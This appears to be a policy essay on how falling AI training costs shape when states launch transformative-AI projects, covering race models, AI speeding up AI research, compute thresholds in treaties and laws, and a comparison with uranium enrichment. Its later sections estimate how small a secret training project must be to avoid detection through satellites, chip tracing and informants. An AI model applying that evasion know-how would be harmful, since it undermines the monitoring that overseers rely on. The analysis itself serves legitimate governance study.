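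Part of the preparation is gaining experience, and a team may have to do the work on a smaller scale to get it. Before expanding, the Human Genome Project's managers paid for pilot projects to read about 3% of the genome. *The Bermuda Triangle* reports that they wanted a tested approach and a number of experienced groups. In AI, Sevilla and colleagues point to the log that Meta's engineers kept while training the language model OPT. The engineers couldn't keep training going on a cluster of 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time, because they had to find so many of the faults by hand. A new team that buys better chips in three years will still have to learn how to keep a large cluster running.

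A reader of Centauri Dreams ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. Years later, a $400 home computer could have repeated it in under two hours. Waiting would have saved nearly all the money, but the reader would not have written and tested the program, or learned from it, in 1982.

People's work also limits how much time a project can save. Suppose a ten-year project needs five years of research by people, then five years of computing for the final training run. If the research takes five years whenever it starts, a project that begins now will finish in almost exactly five years, because by then the computing will take less than two days. Waiting a year to start the research delays the finish by about a year, unless AI learns to do some of that work in the meantime. Such a project should hire researchers and run small experiments now, prepare its buildings and power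 supply in time for the final run, and buy the chips for that run as late as its suppliers allow.

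## Why falling costs could lead a state to start early

Starting a project too soon wastes money, but a state that starts too late loses time and can miss out on the benefits entirely if a rival builds transformative AI first. Falling costs give the state a reason to wait, because its own project will be cheaper next year. They also give it a reason to start early, because rivals that can't afford a project now will be able to afford one as costs fall.

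Falling costs give a state a reason to start early only if they also help a rival build transformative AI first. A state with no rivals should respond to falling costs by waiting. How early a state with rivals should start depends on how soon one of them could succeed and how much being first is worth.

### The value of keeping a choice open

An investor who can postpone a project but can't undo it should compare building now with building later, not with never building. McDonald and Siegel (1986) showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that the common business rule of investing whenever the benefits exceed the costs is wrong for such projects. An investor who waits can still build if the prospects improve and can drop the plan if they get worse. Economists call the value of this freedom the option value of waiting, and an investor gives it up by building.

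In the simplest version of the model, the cost is fixed and the benefit rises and falls at random, with no trend. The investor should build once the benefit reaches *ε* ÷ (*ε* − 1) times the cost, where

*ε* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*ρ* ÷ *σ*²)

Here *ρ* is the discount rate and *σ*² is the yearly variance of the benefit's growth. If both are 0.02, *ε* is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. When the benefit only equals the cost, building today gains the investor nothing, but being able to wait is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

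The 1982 working paper of the same name also covers a prize that could suddenly become worthless, for instance because a competitor brings out a better product. It adds the yearly chance of this to the discount rate. If that chance is 10%, *ρ* rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and *ε* from 2 to 4, so the investor should still wait, but only until the benefit is 1.33 times the cost.

### A start date with a rival

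In that model, waiting helps because the future is uncertain. It also helps when costs are certain to fall, and a simple model can compare that gain with the danger from a rival. The numbers here are illustrative.

A state wants a prize worth *V*. The project costs *C*, which falls at a rate *g*. The discount rate is *r*, and *h* is the yearly rate at which a rival may win, so a rival with an *h* of 1 would take one year on average. The project succeeds as soon as the state pays for it, and the state gets nothing if the rival wins first. If the state plans to start after *S* years, its expected gain is

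e^(−(*h* + *r*) × *S*) × (*V* − cost after *S* years)

At any moment, waiting saves money at a rate of *g* × *C* a year, but it costs the state (*h* + *r*) × (*V* − *C*) a year in delay and risk. The best time to start is when the two are equal, which happens when the cost has fallen to

*C* = *V* × (*h* + *r*) ÷ (*h* + *r* + *g*)

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, the project would cost 800 today, and *r* is 0.05. Suppose also that *g* is 1.38, the rate used earlier for the case where each year methods improve 3-fold and hardware improves by a third.

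| Rival's yearly rate (*h*) | Start when the cost reaches | Best wait | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | 35 | 2.3 years | 862 |
| 0.2 | 153 | 14 months | 628 |
| 1 | 432 | 5 months | 355 |
| 3 | 688 | 6 weeks | 224 |

Starting today would gain 200 in every row, so the state should wait at least a little even when a rival would win within four months on average. It should start at once only if it expects the rival to win in less than about ten weeks. But if the state ignores the rival and waits 2.3 years when *h* is 1, there is a 90% chance that the rival will already have won, and the expected gain drops to 89.

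Falling costs should worry a state mainly because they raise *h*, an effect that a constant *h* leaves out. Suppose the rival can spend only 80, a tenth of today's cost. It is no threat for the first 20 months, until the cost falls to 80. The state should then start immediately, even if the rival would have only a 7% chance of winning each year from that point. If methods improved 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the cost would reach 80 after 11 months.

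The danger could also rise abruptly. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that researchers may at some point understand the remaining steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) well enough for a crash program to get there much sooner. States that notice this could quickly become less open and less willing to cooperate.

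Real projects also take time. If this one took a year, the state would have to start after eight months to finish before its rival could afford to begin, and it would pay about 318 instead of 80. The higher price is worth paying if the rival would otherwise win quickly, with an *h* of 1.

A strong rival hurries a state that can still win, but a rival that is already close can lead the state to wait longer. If the project takes one year and *h* is 1 from the beginning, the state would probably lose a race that it entered today. Its best wait grows from five months to more than 14, because a project with such poor odds is worth funding only when it is cheap.

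The outcome is worse if two identical states both reason this way and whichever starts first wins. If one plans to start in five months, the other does better to start a day earlier, and the same reasoning moves both start dates toward today. If both start today, each pays 800 for an even chance at 1,000 and loses 300 on average. If they instead waited 2.3 years and shared a single project, each would gain 431, but each would have to trust the other to wait.

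### Why an agreement may not hold

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why states that expect a shift in power may be unable to trust each other. In its model, two states divide something valuable every year, and either can go to war to take all of it for good. Even if they know each other's strength and intentions perfectly, they can't make a binding promise about how they will behave once one of them has grown stronger.

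Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 a year and each state values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, which makes the prize worth 10 in all. One state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 2. If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the entire prize for this year, worth 1. From next year, the state could expect only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 from war, so the rival will offer just enough to match that, or 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.9, less than the 5 it expects from fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

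In general, it attacks when

*δ* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c* × (1 − *δ*)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of victory now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and *δ* is the weight it gives to next year. A permanent split of 60% to 40% would have been better than war for both, but the rising state would have no reason to honor it. Fearon stresses that the declining state is not afraid of being attacked later. It is afraid of the peace it will have to accept.

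Falling AI costs could cause this kind of shift. A state that leads because it can outspend everyone else will lose some of that advantage as the price comes down, so it could try to build transformative AI before others can afford to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that there is a significant risk another state will attack first. Starting early can therefore pass the problem to the rival, which becomes the state that expects to decline.

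Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power. Advanced chips are a plausible example, since a state that gives them up now will be able to demand less later. However, Fearon describes one way the rising state can avoid an attack, by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. For AI, that might mean sharing chips or access to the finished system, but the other state would have to believe that the rising state had held back nothing important.

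### AI that speeds up AI research

The case for waiting depends on a latecomer being able to use much of what others learn in the meantime. This is less likely if the leaders' progress comes from AI systems that only they have.

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

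Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeps to the old pace while the leader moves twice as fast. After a year, the follower would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's position. The follower falls further behind even though its own costs are falling.

However, the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports a new pace of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The follower's lag would grow from six months to just over seven at the low end of that range, and to almost two and a half years at the high end.

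The evidence is also hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. If that reason is sincere, Anthropic expects that followers could use some of its methods, so its lead depends partly on keeping those methods secret.

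In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so if software alone has doubled the overall pace, it must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, the labor speedup must be the square of the software speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. Keeping up the faster pace gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

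The squaring step assumes that extra labor can make up for scarce compute fairly easily, but economists disagree about this. If labor is a poor substitute, AI would have to be helping even more to produce the same doubling. Cotra compares a 10-fold speedup to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. If that is right, a state that starts late could not make up the difference with a larger staff and would need AI systems of similar quality.

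It could rent or download some of them, but the leaders' best systems may not be available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump in progress followed by a return to the old rate. Including recent unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A state that watches only public releases may therefore underestimate how far behind it is.

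OpenAI's figures show that AI research still depends on people. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of AI a day. A latecomer with equally good models would still need a large budget to use them in the same way.

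Much depends on whether the acceleration leads to further acceleration, which Forethought thinks could happen even without new chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within that time. These are reasons for a state to take a high *h* seriously, but they rest heavily on one company's data and on tasks with clear answers.

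Private progress also changes *g*, because costs fall more slowly for a latecomer that can't use the leaders' methods. If its costs fell only as fast as hardware improves, by about a third a year, and *h* were 1, the best wait in the earlier example would shrink from five months to three weeks. If leaders stop sharing what they learn, a state that still has a chance of winning gains very little by waiting.

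### Reasons to let someone else go first

The best open-weight models are currently only about four months behind the frontier. If transformative AI turns out to be as easy to copy as today's models, a state could let others pay for the first attempt and then build its own version.

Being first would be worth much less if rivals could copy the system quickly. Suppose that the prize of 1,000 in the earlier example consists of benefits worth 50 a year forever, discounted at 5%, and that rivals can copy the system after four months. The first state then has the benefits to itself for only four months, which is worth about 17. If a state loses nothing else by coming second, it would be foolish to pay 800 today to be first. McDonald and Siegel call an investor in this position an "unprotected innovator," who earns profits only until others copy the product.

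A four-month lead would be worth far more if the leader could use it to stop everyone else or to build a much better system in that time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for a government program, says that superintelligence could give an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it. People therefore disagree about when to start largely because they disagree about whether leads will grow or shrink. Open models' average lag has grown only slightly, which is some evidence against a runaway lead, but it is little guide to systems that companies haven't released.

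An early start can also speed up the rival it was meant to beat. When Celera announced its plan to sequence the human genome, the public project brought its own deadline forward. Suppose a state's project takes a year and the rival's *h* is 0.2 as long as the rival sees no reason to hurry. The state would have an 82% chance of finishing first. If the rival noticed the project and its *h* rose to 1, that chance would drop to 37%. If starting early was barely worth its cost at 82%, it would be a bad mistake at 37%.

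Racing also affects how safely each side works. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a caution of

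*μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*)

or 1 if that is lower. Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, which is 0 if a team would be equally happy to see another win safely and 1 if it would get nothing from that. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a caution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. When differences in skill are large enough, caution rarely decides who wins, and all the teams can afford to be careful.

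The average chance of disaster in these two examples also rises, to 67% and 83%, if each team learns its own skill before it chooses. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to stay in the race, and a strong team no longer needs to be as careful as it could be. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the risk rises further as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

Falling costs increase the risk of disaster by letting more teams enter. That risk makes an early start look less attractive than the simple start-date model suggests, because that model ignores the chance of losing the prize to a disaster. With a 50% chance of disaster, a prize of 1,000 is worth at most 500 on average, which is less than the 800 the project would cost today, even before counting any damage. The race model leaves out regulation, agreements and teams that learn from each other's accidents, so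 its percentages are not forecasts. But it gives a state a reason to care about how a race is run as well as who wins it.

### What states have proposed and done

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a Manhattan Project-style program to race to develop AGI. The Department of Energy has since repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025).

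Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that such a program could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. They assumed that the government would pool private AI computing and spend 0.8% of output on the program, or about $244 billion a year today, for three years. The United States spent that share on NASA at the height of the Apollo program, and half that share on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

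The run would use the equivalent of 27 million H100s and draw 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average consumption. Berg and Ho thought power would not be the main obstacle, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could claim priority. They were more worried about the supply of chips during a conflict over Taiwan, and about the smaller test runs engineers need before scaling up so far.

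Falling chip prices play only a small part in this estimate, which assumes that chips improve 1.3-fold a year and that the government buys some every year. If the government saved all $732 billion and spent it at third-year prices, it would get 27% more computing power for the same final run. But it would have to buy about three years' worth of chips at once, and would have none for experiments in the meantime. Because supply is limited, a government planning on this scale would have to buy early, even though chips would be cheaper later.

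Private capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times the budget Berg and Ho imagined. A national project would therefore add more by pooling resources than by spending money. They estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project 4 to 5 times more compute and move it about a year ahead.

Other proposals deal mainly with security. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that American laboratories are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army play a supporting role similar to the one it had in the original project, when it built and guarded the secret cities where scientists developed the atomic bomb. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that around 2026 or 2027 the US government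 would start to ask seriously whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Two of the best-known government AI programs have broader aims than building transformative AI. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the Genesis Mission, which combines federal data, supercomputers and AI models. The order compares the urgency of the work to that of the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery. China's "AI Plus" plan, which its State Council published in August 2025, focuses on getting existing AI adopted. It aims for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

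China has made an earlier start on chips. In 2024 it set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Factories take years to build and improve, so a country under export controls has good reason to start early even if it doesn't think transformative AI is close.

Officials mostly justify these efforts by pointing to rivals, security and economic growth, not falling costs. The Commission's recommendation describes a race, but does not argue that lower costs will soon allow others to enter it. Of any leader, President Trump probably came closest to making that argument, in January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors. He called it a wake-up call for American industry, but also welcomed the prospect of getting the same results for less money. His response covered both effects of falling costs, though he was talking about companies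 rather than the timing of a state project.

A comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* summarizes Aschenbrenner's view that better algorithms will become national security secrets, because each one reduces the cost of the computing cluster a rival would need. The post treats his premises as believable but disputes his conclusion that the government will take over AI research. If governments came to share Aschenbrenner's view, they could keep methods secret as well as start early. Secrecy would slow the fall in costs for everyone else, including any state that had planned to wait.

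## Why falling costs make secret projects easier, and what limits them

Even if a government keeps its AI methods secret, outsiders could notice the project from the chips, power, buildings, money and staff it uses. Falling costs reduce most of these. A project that needs less training compute can finish in the same time with fewer chips, which take up less space, draw less electricity and cost less. More states and companies can then afford to try, and each attempt is harder to notice.

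This argument holds only if the developer is aiming for a fixed level of capability. If it spends the savings on a better model, as the leading companies have done so far, the project's footprint won't shrink. A project can stay small only if its developer accepts a capability that others could have reached earlier with more chips.

Falling costs also favor secret projects that start late, because later projects can be smaller and easier to hide. A state that fears a rival may start early anyway, but it will have more to hide. If it waits until the project is small, public developers will probably build transformative AI first, unless they have stopped. Late secret projects are therefore most worrying during a halt, although a halt would also slow the research that makes them smaller.

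### A compute limit that stays the same

Suppose a dangerous capability needs a training run of 10^27 FLOP today, and governments ban all runs above 10^25 FLOP. The capability needs 100 times more compute than the limit allows. If better methods reduce that requirement by a factor *a* each year, the capability falls under the limit after

ln 100 ÷ ln *a* years.

A 100-fold improvement in methods takes 4.2 years if they improve 3-fold a year, 2 years at 10-fold and 1.5 years at 20-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, projected the 20-fold rate for the following year.

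As the computation needed for training falls, a project needs fewer chips, less money and less power. The figures in the table are for a six-month run on H100 chips, assuming that each chip costs $26,000 and works at 40% of its peak speed. The power figures use the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

| | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
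|---|---|---|---|
| H100s needed | 158,000 | 15,800 | 1,580 |
| Power | 206 megawatts | 21 megawatts | 2 megawatts |
| Price of the chips | $4.1 billion | $410 million | $41 million |
| When 3-fold progress gets there | Today | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| When 10-fold progress gets there | Today | 1 year | 2 years |
| When 20-fold progress gets there | Today | 9 months | 1.5 years |

Better chips make the run cheaper but don't change these dates, because the limit is on the number of operations. If price-performance improves 49% a year, the last run's chips would cost about $8 million after 4.2 years instead of $41 million.

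To keep the original 100-fold margin, governments would have to lower the limit every year. At the 10-fold rate, the limit would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP in three years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computing in 18 days, so inspectors would have to cover small companies and university laboratories.

It is unclear how fast the compute needed for a given capability will fall. It may fall much faster once someone has reached that capability, and small training runs may gain less than large ones. A cautious regulator should plan for the fast rates, and a project that has to pay for its own training should budget for the slow ones.

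### What outsiders could find

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), examines how large a facility has to be for outsiders to find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly with satellite images, if the owners don't try to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to find. If owners do try to hide them, outsiders can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although those near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

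By these estimates, the 10^27 FLOP run in the table would be hard to hide, but the 10^25 run would be well below the size that outsiders can reliably find. The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes from one open test, in which a program that sorted satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Sales records give a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden project. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A project with a million H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. That is over 100 times 10^26 FLOP, a level the largest known training runs have likely passed. Even 10,000 H100s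 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project expects less computing power to stay hidden. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. The group calculates that a country secretly training AI on the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Today 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, but the scenario's agreement starts in 2029, when the number would probably be far higher.

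Smugglers can already move many chips without governments stopping them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them, so if the central estimate is right, less than half of the smuggling left public evidence. These figures make it harder to believe that governments could quickly find nearly every chip. They don't show that China has a hidden AI project, because smuggled chips may still end up in well-known data centers.

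These estimates describe how many chips could stay hidden, but the chance that a project stays secret also depends on how many people know about it and for how long. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of giving it away, a project known to 100 people has a 10% chance of exposure in the first year. With 1,000 people the chance is 63%, the same as for 100 people over ten years. A project with fewer chips may need more time, which gives outsiders longer to discover it.

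Real leaks aren't independent events, and states can watch their staff closely. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people without the public learning its purpose, though Soviet spies learned it. But human sources can reveal a project even when its buildings are too small for satellites to identify. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programs and checks on who has held each chip should remain useful even if developers spread their work over relatively small clusters.

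### Agreements that restrict research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that accounts for the falling requirements for building AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

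The limit on further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. This makes sense because such training can add a lot of capability with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for particular tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. But if training methods kept getting 3 times more efficient each year, a capability that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start would need only 10^22 after 4.2 years, and the same cluster could train it in 18 days. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient methods and lets governments revise the limits.

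Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed about 7-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing. Under their proposal, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and allow only approved methods in monitored training runs. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the restrictions could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

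If the restrictions worked, a secret project would gain much less from waiting, because it would have to discover better methods itself. The restrictions would not undo progress already made. *The Closing Window* classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research.

Four other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The gap between the lowest and highest limits equals about six years of progress at 3-fold a year, or three years at 10-fold. An agreement with a low limit and no restrictions on research could therefore become as permissive within a few years as one with a much higher limit.

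Growth in computing power can undermine a pause even if methods don't improve. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months during a pause. A rival that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. Monitoring is worth its cost to both sides only if the leader gets at least 6.9 months' warning, so the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make an agreement unsustainable from the start.

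These figures come from an illustrative example, and they look much worse than the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade. They differ largely because Gan's rival can use a whole national program, whereas the hidden project in Plan A has 1.5% of the chips. An agreement could therefore withstand a small secret project and still fail if a major country used its monitored chips for banned work and others responded too slowly.

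Plan A's pause is also time-limited, running from 2035 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that mutual verification will become impossible once dangerous AI can be trained on hardware a university might have, and that stopping progress entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian. It instead favors using the time to make AI safe within a decade or two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could last several decades, so it depends much more on whether governments can stop the research.

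### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can update the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't need the full approval of Parliament.

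California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. The legislature must pass a new law to adopt them, so California will probably adjust more slowly than the EU can.

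Both laws regulate companies that release models openly, and neither does much to help find a secret project. Even for open developers, a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. As spending rises, more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. As methods improve, developers can train equally capable models without reaching the threshold. Raising it would spare regulators some unnecessary work but leave more capable models unregulated, and lowering it would do the opposite.

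*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." A model's risk also depends on how much computing it uses when it runs, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. That is a good objection to relying on compute alone. But regulators can check compute before a model is finished, when they can't yet test its abilities, so a threshold they revise often is still a useful first filter.

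### What a secret project gives up

A secret project can't recruit openly. Few people can advance frontier AI, and they tend to know each other's work. *The Closing Window* argues that others might notice if a government hired many of the best. A state could rely on people who already work for it, but it would then have less experience keeping a large training run going. This limit weakens as methods become public and AI systems take over more of the research.

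A secret project also has no customers, so its owner has to provide all its money. That could be fatal for a company, but a large state could easily afford the $4.1 billion of chips for the biggest run in the table. Having no customers may also make training harder, even for a state. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the objection that developers might need to learn from many users' interactions to train powerful models. Developers can replace some of those interactions with tasks that a computer checks automatically, but that is harder for work whose quality only people can judge.

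A secret project needs many more chips if it runs experiments alongside its final training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Suppose the final run takes an eighth of a project's research and training compute, as Anthropic's largest run may have done in 2025. If the project does all of this work in the same six months, it needs about 12,700 H100s, instead of the 1,580 needed for the 10^25 FLOP run alone. That would put it back above the size at which outsiders can find most facilities that nobody has tried to hide. Copying a known result takes fewer experiments, so this limit matters most for secret projects that are trying to be first.

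The finished model also needs chips to run on, but a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on far fewer. An open model the size of Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100s, so the 1,580 chips in the table could hold about 88 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. That could be enough for cyberattacks or for research on better AI, but not to do a large share of a country's work. AI that did that much work would also be impossible to keep secret. A state could therefore hide the development of transformative AI more easily than its use.

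### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Uranium enrichment is the best-known case of a dangerous technology that came to need far less space, labor and electricity. A state can make material for a bomb by separating the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction from the common form. During the Second World War, the United States did part of this work at Oak Ridge, in a plant that pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, who describes a 44-acre building that employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

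By the 1960s engineers could separate uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges instead. Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The plant may be smaller partly because it produces less, but the newer process is also far more efficient. In 2008 Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that centrifuges had become the main method of enrichment and would soon replace the last two diffusion plants.

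Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) uses the history of centrifuges in twenty countries to argue that nearly all states could now build basic ones without foreign help or controlled materials. Secret programs are also extremely hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp concludes that controls on technology are no longer enough, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, which suggests that being able to run a small, hidden program doesn't by itself lead every capable state to build a bomb.

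The comparison is weaker for hardware. A state can make basic centrifuges itself, but AI developers depend on a chip industry dominated by a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments can therefore track new AI chips in a way they can't track centrifuge parts. That advantage would shrink if older or more ordinary chips became good enough.

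Another difference is that, as Kemp points out, the technology needed for nuclear weapons had stood still while states' own abilities grew. A 1960s bomb design still produces a working weapon, but an AI model that was the best in the world four years ago gives its owner little advantage over rivals who have kept improving theirs. During a worldwide halt, the leading models would stop improving, so a secret AI project would much more closely resemble a secret enrichment plant.

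A trained model is also much easier to spread than enriched uranium. Each bomb needs its own material, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. *The Closing Window* doubts that a state could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors who find an enrichment plant can stop it from producing more, but if they find an AI project after its training run has finished, they may be too late even if they shut down every chip in the building.
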